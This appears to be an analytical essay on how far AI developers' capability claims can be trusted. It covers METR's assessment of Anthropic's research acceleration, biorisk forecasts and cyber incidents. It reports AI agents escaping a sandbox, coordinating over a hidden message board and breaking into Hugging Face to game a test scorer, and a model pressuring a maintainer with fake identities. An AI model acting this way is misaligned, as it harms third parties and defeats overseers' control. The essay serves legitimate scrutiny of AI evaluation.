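METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. On 5 November, METR published what Anthropic allowed it to, under the title *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration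 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Much of the public case depends on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It found that scores have since risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

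That interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

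The estimate also depends on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. thezvi concedes that the released models alone would fit a one-time jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change of pace look more likely, so an outsider with only the public models could have used METR's method and reached a different conclusion.

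METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores. If a model had inflated those scores by cheating, METR would have depended largely on Anthropic to notice.

METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Unlike the interval around 1.9, this range is an opinion, and it takes into account evidence that METR wasn't allowed to publish. Most of the team agreed, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement.

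According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes METR's judgement a little more credible, since it didn't simply confirm what the team already believed.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that Anthropic didn't speed up by increasing its training compute faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses how uncertain this is. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more.

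METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's earlier explanation of Mythos Preview's results, which *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* summarises. Anthropic saw scores start to rise faster and attributed the change to human research. A model's score reflects the work that went into building it, so any help the model gives researchers appears only in its successors' scores. AI could therefore have contributed little to Mythos Preview's score but a lot to the scores of later models.

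Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. METR reports that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". thezvi writes that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing better AI systems without people) may be less than a year away. METR published no such forecast. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it isn't confident that it found them all.

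METR gives several reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. The index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at open-ended work. METR may also have given too little weight to factors other than AI. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the later acceleration would be a return to normal.

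METR also gives reasons why the estimate may be too low, in a summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Some growth rates had recently risen again, further automation could increase the pace, and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, which can hide further progress.

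### Why METR discounted a twelvefold speed-up

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji reactions on how much more productive AI made them. In October, the average answer for the most capable internal model was about 12 times, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two reasons: people answered with little effort, and a gain in one person's work doesn't mean an equal gain for the company. Suppose half the time in a research project goes to work that AI can speed up, and the other half to waiting for training runs. If AI makes the first half 6 times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.7 times as fast. If AI makes it 12 times as fast, the project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Staff could therefore report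 that their own productivity had doubled when the project had sped up by only about 8%.

METR had objected to Anthropic's use of staff surveys before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered poor evidence because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR has been consistent in this, since it wanted better evidence for a reassuring claim in May and discounted an alarming one in November.

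Another survey had estimated that Mythos made Anthropic employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people had spent answering it. Redwood Research argued that if the company didn't think the survey meant much, it should say so or leave the survey out.

Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become harder to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower in early 2025. It tried again with newer tools, but the data were an unreliable measure of what those tools could do. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this probably made the measured speed-up smaller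 than the real one. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

The amount of code staff produce doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The company says in *When AI builds itself* that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, still estimates from the eightfold increase, using standard economic models, that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him, and the assumption about quality is doubtful when a model can write code faster than anyone can read it. Even if Kwa is right,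 doubling a researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace at which Anthropic's models improve.

### Does METR contradict Anthropic?

At first sight METR seems to contradict Anthropic, which has said several times that AI has not doubled the pace of its research. But the published figures measure different things:

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | benchmark progress, without the newest unreleased models |
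| 1.9 times | METR | benchmark progress after October 2025 and before |
| about 2 times | METR's overall judgement | improvement on well-specified tasks now and in March 2024–October 2025 |
| less than 2 times | Anthropic's August risk report | research with AI and without it |
| 8 times | Anthropic | code merged per engineer in 2026 and in 2021–2024 |
| 12 times | staff polls | a person's own work with AI and without it |

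METR says its speed-up estimate of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The figures don't conflict, and 1.7 is well within METR's interval. thezvi reports that the Opus 5.5 card, published about six weeks before METR's report, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

Anthropic's statements about a doubling, including the one in the Opus 5.5 card, concern only the acceleration caused by AI. METR's central estimates don't show AI causing a doubling either. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. At the top of METR's range, where the pace has tripled, the same share would mean AI alone had raised it to 2.6 times the old rate. METR's estimates are therefore consistent with AI having more than doubled the pace, but they don't establish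 it.

There is a real disagreement about the models Anthropic had by 15 July. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. The company had become less confident about this because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate. METR also read the private version of the report. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

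The estimate of 1.97 is below two, but it is uncertain enough that the true figure could easily be above two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR is right, because someone who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was further from a doubling than Anthropic itself believed.

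The difference matters because Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI research apparently depends on a doubling. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading METR's longer assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works there, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". These positions are compatible, since a company can cross an early-warning threshold while the danger is still low.

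### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's findings did depend on it, and METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted evidence, which a table describes in general terms, includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods), and details of forecasts and bottlenecks.

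The remaining evidence is mostly an index that is consistent with any value from 1.1 to 2.9, some interview remarks and a set of polls that METR itself discounts. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) lists most of these limitations and still considers the central finding significant. That is reasonable for someone who trusts METR, but on the public evidence alone it is hard to choose between a slight acceleration and a near tripling.

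The redactions matter more because the hidden evidence is ambiguous. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Another expert might have looked at the same data and settled on 1.4. Outsiders can't check, so they have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

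Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

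This is a good reason to hide a training method, but a much weaker one to tell the public only "not yet by a factor of 2" when the private report called a higher figure plausible, because knowing that wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. Brinsa also objects to the delay. He argues that if models help to build their successors, oversight has to happen between an advance inside the company and its disclosure. METR's report came out nearly four months after the models covered by the August risk report.

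thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them as the price of getting a report at all. He wants Congress to subpoena the full version. This would meet part of McCandlish's objection, since legislators could read the evidence without publishing it, though every extra reader makes a leak more likely.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. To answer METR, the analysis needs to state how much of the speed-up Anthropic attributes to AI and whether the company thinks it has crossed its threshold.

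### Who pays the evaluators, and who lets them in

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it does accept free access and tokens from AI companies. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided them. At Anthropic, METR used the tokens mostly to analyse data. The access is probably worth more to METR, because without it there would have been nothing to analyse. METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access.

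Anthropic also controlled part of what METR could investigate. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring AI's effect on research. They presumably helped METR avoid mistakes, but they may also have passed on some of their assumptions. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

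All of this could make an evaluator too lenient toward the developer. METR's record is fairly good evidence that it wasn't, because it called Anthropic's argument inadequate in May and still got deeper access in August. Its November finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before is harder to classify as lenient or harsh. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might have welcomed the finding.

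Government institutes don't need donations, but they too depend on developers for early access, and their results can also complicate a developer's account. For example, Anthropic put AISI's sevenfold figure for Mythos 5 compromising safety research tasks under a reassuring headline. Both could be fair if the rate was tiny to begin with, so readers also need to know the rate. Bot Mutiny reports that in another AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Anthropic disclosed the behaviour, and AISI said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

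Anthropic has also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, as part of its proposal to slow AI development. McCandlish says METR's project began well before that commitment and is separate from it, but shows why embedded evaluators are a good idea. Three of Anthropic's training runs finished during or shortly before METR's 11 weeks there, so findings from a visit like that soon go out of date, and embedded evaluators could help keep them current. METR (2025) had already planned to assess whole companies at regular intervals, partly using information requested from them, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry.

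Embedded evaluators could also stay to check whether a company fixes the problems they find. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting the live system, but METR has not verified this. An evaluator who stayed could rerun the tests, but the company could still decide how much of the result to publish unless the terms also changed.

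## How have earlier warnings and reassurances held up?

People who can't check a developer's claim when it comes out can sometimes check it later against what happened. This works only if the claim has a date and is worded definitely enough to turn out wrong. Most of the best-known claims lack one or the other.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and released one that MIT Technology Review puts at 8% of the size. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts, and spam. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", though many people remember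 the announcement as a claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release.

OpenAI described GPT-2's ability modestly, saying that it wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects, did badly on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, research partners later confirmed that the model's output could be as credible as New York Times articles.

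The misuse OpenAI feared from GPT-2 didn't appear. By August 2019, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released. That was weak evidence at the time, because OpenAI was most worried about the version it hadn't released. But five other groups had already replicated the full model, and OpenAI released its own that November. OpenAI's post can be read as warning that GPT-2 itself would do serious harm, or that language models would make deceptive text cheap to produce. The first warning was probably wrong. Few people would dispute the second now, though it took better models to make it true.

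### Amodei's testimony in 2023

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 post, was running Anthropic by July 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee about its work with biosecurity experts. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said that some steps in causing biological harm need knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The models of the day could supply some of it, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems of "2-3 years" later, he saw a "substantial risk" that, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", AI would "fill in all the missing pieces".

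The condition got lost as other people repeated the warning. The spoken remarks quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* don't include it. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that he feared this could happen "in as little as two years". Its readers might have concluded in July 2025 that he was wrong, since nobody had reported such a weapon, but the written claim was about what models could do without safeguards by July 2026.

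Amodei based his forecast on the growth of three inputs. The number of chips used to train a model was rising two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Together, these multiply to roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over the two to three years of the forecast. Such figures can support a prediction that models will improve a great deal, but not a prediction of which steps of making a weapon they will have mastered by a particular date.

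To judge the outcome fairly, we need to look at models without safeguards. By 2025 they were outscoring virologists on written troubleshooting questions, and in May of that year Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help novices. But "all the missing pieces" is a demanding standard, and in Anthropic's 2026 trial, no biologist using Mythos Preview produced a protocol free of critical failures. Models had improved in the way Amodei described but, on the public evidence, hadn't got as far as he feared. That doesn't refute him, because something can be a substantial risk and still not happen.

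### Experts' forecasts of biological risk

A number is easier to score than "substantial". Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They also asked how the probability would change if AI gained certain abilities. The median expert's answers, as given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, included these:

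| Scenario | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The experts thought that precautions would remove about 90% of the extra risk in the influenza scenario. The numbers are clearly rough, though. Strangely, the estimated risk rises more with a good score on a written test than with half of all non-experts being able to make influenza.

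Most participants didn't expect AI to match the best team of virologists until after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. If we take the experts' figures at face value, their estimate of the risk should then have risen fivefold.

Forecasters' estimate of the risk apparently didn't change. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 forecasters later in 2025 for the laboratory trial with novices, their median estimate of the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. Many of them may not have been in the earlier group, and the survey defined an outbreak slightly more broadly. They may also have been counting on safeguards, or have decided that the test score meant less than the earlier group had thought.

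Forecasters had expected high test scores to come later than they did, but they overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory. The median virologist predicted that 40% of novices with models would complete the trial's core laboratory tasks, and the median superforecaster predicted 16%, but only 5.2% did. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk and nine raised it.

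### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it called GTG-1002, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used its programming tool Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. It called this the first documented large cyberattack carried out "without substantial human intervention".

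The same report contained reasons for doubt. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had discovered, so the hackers had to check its work. It relied mostly on common open-source tools. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

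Security researchers objected mainly that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that help defenders recognise an attack. Without them, other organisations couldn't search their own records for the campaign or check who was behind it. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers hadn't invented anything. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that hackers could get more cooperation from these models than anyone else could.

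Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% is also hard to test because it depends on what you count. An ordinary scanning program sends thousands of requests after a person presses a key, so it is over 99% autonomous if you count actions, even though it is not an AI hacker. To judge Anthropic's claim, outsiders would need a list of the decisions in one break-in and who made each of them.

Later evidence makes Anthropic's claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it. Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months after the report, completed most of the steps in AISI's simulated network in its best attempt, with no human help. That network had no defenders, though, and the hackers had used earlier models. Beaumont's point has also held up. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial from October 2026 reprinted in The Korea Times, says that AI-enabled hacking has so far meant faster or more sophisticated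 use of traditional methods. An attack can be highly autonomous and still use old techniques, so Anthropic and Beaumont could both be right.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Eight months later, OpenAI's own agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, and this time the public got a much fuller account. OpenAI had been testing two models on ExploitGym, the large set of exploit-writing tasks, in an environment without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began escaping that environment on 8 July 2026 and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

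In its system card for GPT-5.6, dated 9 July, OpenAI wrote that the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a cheaper model had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". It rated Sol High in cybersecurity, but not Critical. In August, the company described the intrusion as proof that agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments".

The two statements are about different models, so the second doesn't refute the first. An unreleased research model, about the same size as Sol and trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage. Sol's confirmed part was smaller. One Sol agent reproduced an exploit that another agent had already developed and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but the server blocked its attempts to get further. The card's claim about Sol still holds, at least by OpenAI's account, and OpenAI gave Sol's August version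 the same High rating. But someone who read the card as a description of what OpenAI's models could do in July would have been badly misled.

The card's main test for the Critical level also had little in common with the way the agents got in. OpenAI had tested whether Sol could build complete exploits for widely used, well-protected software such as web browsers. The agents got into Hugging Face by combining exposed login credentials with flaws in less prominent software. A model can fail at the first task and still do the second, so failing this test is weak evidence that a model can't break into a company. OpenAI had conceded something like this in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, which said that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used".

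The agents also worked together, which a test of a single agent wouldn't measure. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study of the incident for METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task.

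How much of this was ability, and how much was bad containment? Each stage involved some of both:

| Stage | What the agents did | What went wrong with the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting each other | Used folder names in a software store as messages | Supposedly isolated agents shared the store, and others had left messages there since May |
| Reaching the internet | Exploited a previously unknown flaw in the store | OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken the store over |
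| Entering Hugging Face | Built exploits and extended their access | Users' credentials were sitting in a public dataset |
| Going unnoticed | Made little effort to hide from people | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only after Hugging Face had disclosed it |

OpenAI had other chances to stop. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to end the run. The Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times attributes recent incidents more to "oversight and engineering flaws" than to new capabilities. That is partly true of this incident, since better isolation might have kept the same agents from getting out. But much weaker agents in the same leaky environment couldn't have found the unknown flaws or moved through Hugging Face's servers, so the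 incident is still good evidence of ability.

The agents also had to be inclined to attack, not just able to. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks are 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI says that its models can become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software that customers get. That figure comes from the company's preliminary experiments, but if it is even roughly right, the risk from the public version of Sol was much lower than the incident suggests.

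The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI hadn't switched on any check of how answers were obtained, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

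All of this depends heavily on what OpenAI chose to share. Wijk and colleagues had six days on its premises, looked mostly at one week of activity, and had to let the company redact non-public information. They also couldn't run the research model themselves, which commenters complained about on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators later admitted being surprised by the attack and called it "a major warning shot". If someone who studies these risks professionally was surprised, earlier warnings can't have been very specific.

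### Why the record is hard to score

If a warning leads people to take precautions that prevent the harm, it can later look like a false alarm. Amodei made his warning conditional on a lack of guardrails, and Anthropic then added guardrails. Testers can still check whether a model has the abilities described in such a warning by using it without its safeguards, but they can't check whether an attack would have followed if nobody had taken precautions. A forecaster can always say that the precautions prevented the harm, but this is convincing only if there is evidence that the precautions stopped somebody.

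A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability is almost impossible to refute, because it describes the developer's evidence rather than the model. The laboratory trial with novices couldn't refute Anthropic's statement about Opus 4. Even a decisive result would have shown only that the model was less dangerous than Anthropic feared, not that Anthropic could have known this in May 2025. A critic would need to identify a test that was available then and would have settled the question. A developer could therefore say "cannot rule out" about every model with little risk of being proved wrong. A single incident can refute a claim that a danger has been ruled out, so it isn't fair to compare the number of wrong warnings with the number of wrong reassurances.

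Small probabilities are no easier to check, even when forecasters state them exactly. Someone who put the risk of a catastrophic epidemic in 2028 at 0.3% and someone who put it at 1.5% would both expect the year to pass without one. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 250 consecutive years without such an epidemic to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. One such epidemic would favour the higher figure by only 5 to 1.

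Some warnings can't be judged yet. In September 2026, Amodei said that AI agents working as a swarm might turn much of the internet into a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) in the next six to 12 months. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that the severity of such an outcome is little evidence of its probability. The period he gave doesn't end until September 2027, and even if nothing has happened by then, the warning won't have been proved wrong, because he described only a possibility.

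The famous cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose developers publish 200 claims, of which 190 hold up and 10 fail. If 2% of the sound claims and 40% of the failures become famous, there will be about four famous examples of each. Someone who knows only those will think half of all claims fail, when only 5% do. Famous incidents are unrepresentative too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions that METR had documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies, and hardly any of them are as well known as the Hugging Face attack.

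## How could these disagreements be settled?

People who argue about whether a model is dangerous are often arguing about different questions, and no single kind of evidence would settle them all.

Some disagreements are about the facts of a test, such as whether AISLE gave its small models the whole FreeBSD file or only the function with the flaw. The test records contain the answer, so developers can settle many such disputes by publishing the information the STREAM standard lists.

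Other disagreements concern elicitation, as when METR got a much higher score from Claude Sonnet 3.6 than Anthropic got from the newer Sonnet 3.7. If a second tester gets a higher score, the first probably missed something. If skilled, well-funded teams repeatedly fail to beat a score, it is less likely to understate the model's ability, but they can't rule that out.

People can also agree about what a model did in a test but disagree about what it would do in the world. The best evidence for settling that disagreement comes from trials with people and studies of real incidents. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that uplift studies would be the strongest evidence in biology, but argues for a hierarchy in which other tests also count. SecureBio builds such tests, so it has an interest in their being counted, though few people would want to ignore every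 result short of a laboratory trial.

The last kind of disagreement is about how much caution uncertainty warrants. It is partly about values, so testing models can't fully settle it. Suppose two officials agree that a filter on biology questions would cut the yearly chance of an epidemic killing 100,000 people by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 100 lives a year on average. They also agree that the filter would cause 100 deaths a year by delaying medical research. One official considers the benefit and harm equal. The other wants the filter because they think a sudden catastrophe is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years.

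Evidence can still narrow the range they argue over. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that you can't fully see. You know that one side has a star, and three other sides might have one. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, but if they ask whether one could come up, you might say 4/6. CSET recommends mathematical methods that treat these as separate measures, called Belief and Plausibility. A developer who "cannot rule out" a capability is talking about plausibility, while a critic who demands proof of danger is talking about belief. Looking at the hidden sides would bring the two numbers together. Until somebody does, the choice of which number to act on depends partly on which mistake would be worse.

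### Tests that sceptics would accept

Luca Righetti, who later helped run the laboratory trial with novices, argued in 2024 that dangerous-capability tests had become one-sided. He imagined the head of an AI company who wants to know whether a model could teach someone to make a biological weapon. The model does well on a biology quiz, but sceptics say that anyone could have looked up the answers. Experts then write questions that a search engine can't answer, and the model does well on those too, but sceptics object that answering questions isn't the same as planning an experiment. If the model then diagnoses what went wrong in experts' failed experiments, sceptics can say that a novice wouldn't have known what to ask. Failing any of these tests reassures people, but passing one only leads to a harder test, so no result would ever justify an expensive precaution.

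Righetti proposed working backwards from a test that would alarm sceptics if people passed it. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000 and a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab. They would have to find the method, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' identity checks and learn the manual skills, perhaps within three months, with a large prize for success. An expert would supervise, and a trusted team working with the police could take over the most dangerous steps. Everyone would agree beforehand that a pass would justify costly measures.

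He feared that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak. The argument about biology went much as he predicted, although developers did add safeguards. He then worked on a trial that was a milder version of his proposal, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

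One difficulty with the proposal is that people might succeed both with and without the model. That would be frightening, but it would also suggest that restricting the model won't help much. The organisers would need to agree on two thresholds, one for how many people succeed with the model and another for how many more succeed with it than without it. Righetti didn't settle on numbers, but asked whether 5% of people succeeding would be enough to justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50%.

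Forecasts can help settle these disagreements, because sceptics who have written down that a certain result would double their estimate of the risk can't easily dismiss that result later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* describes how 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists recorded in advance how various results of the 2025 trial would change their estimates of biological risk.

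Novices may also be the wrong people to test, since people with some training may gain more from a model. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* predicts that trials for many of the most serious threats will be substantially harder to design and run, and calls for pilot studies now of how much models help experts. It also says nobody knows yet whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

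Delay is a bigger problem. The 2025 trial lasted eight weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before it ended. The results came out six months later. A developer that waited for a trial like this before every release would hardly release anything. GovAI therefore suggests running trials separately from releases, ideally every six months, and using them to check whether people are interpreting the results of cheaper tests correctly. Finding good staff, especially people who can manage the operation, is apparently a bigger obstacle than money.

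Vaccaro and colleagues propose filling the time between trials with a formula that predicts uplift, U, from benchmark scores:

U = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

Researchers would estimate each β from earlier trials, then apply the formula to new models and run another trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift was worrying. This is sensible in principle, but biology has had only one large laboratory trial. Estimating the βs at all requires at least as many trials as there are benchmarks, and estimating them well requires far more.

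### A fair replication of a hacking claim

The argument about Mythos Preview lasted as long as it did partly because almost every comparison changed several things at once. Suppose someone claims that model A finds more vulnerabilities than model B for the same money. To test this fairly, testers would first record the exact version of each model, since critics of Mythos had relied on scores from an early version. They would then pick 40 flaws that maintainers had fixed after both models' training data ended, and give each model the complete code from before the fix, without saying which file to read or what kind of flaw to expect. They would also have to exclude any flaw that either model had helped to find, because that model would have an advantage.

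Each model has a budget of $250 per program, or $10,000 in total, to cover both searching the code and filtering the reports. Each model also runs in two scaffolds, one built by people who believe in model A and one by people who doubt it. Comparing the four combinations of model and scaffold would directly test Fort's claim that the scaffold matters more than the model.

The organisers define success before the test starts. A report counts if it names the right function, explains the cause and supplies an input that triggers the flaw. Reviewers check every report without knowing which model wrote it, including reports of other flaws, since those may be real. Each model also gets some programs that maintainers have already repaired, mixed in without labels, to show how often it reports a flaw that is no longer there.

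Suppose that in one scaffold A finds 16 of the 40 flaws and B finds 8, with 6 in common. Then A alone found 10, and B alone found 2. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Much of the public argument about Mythos concerned only two flaws. If two equally good models were tested on two flaws, and only one model found each flaw, the same model would find both half the time.

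The false alarms could change the verdict. Say A filed 80 reports and B filed 20, none of the extra ones were real, and each took an expert two hours to check at $100 an hour:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 16 | 8 |
| Share of reports that were right | 20% | 40% |
| Cost of running the model | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of checking the reports | $16,000 | $4,000 |
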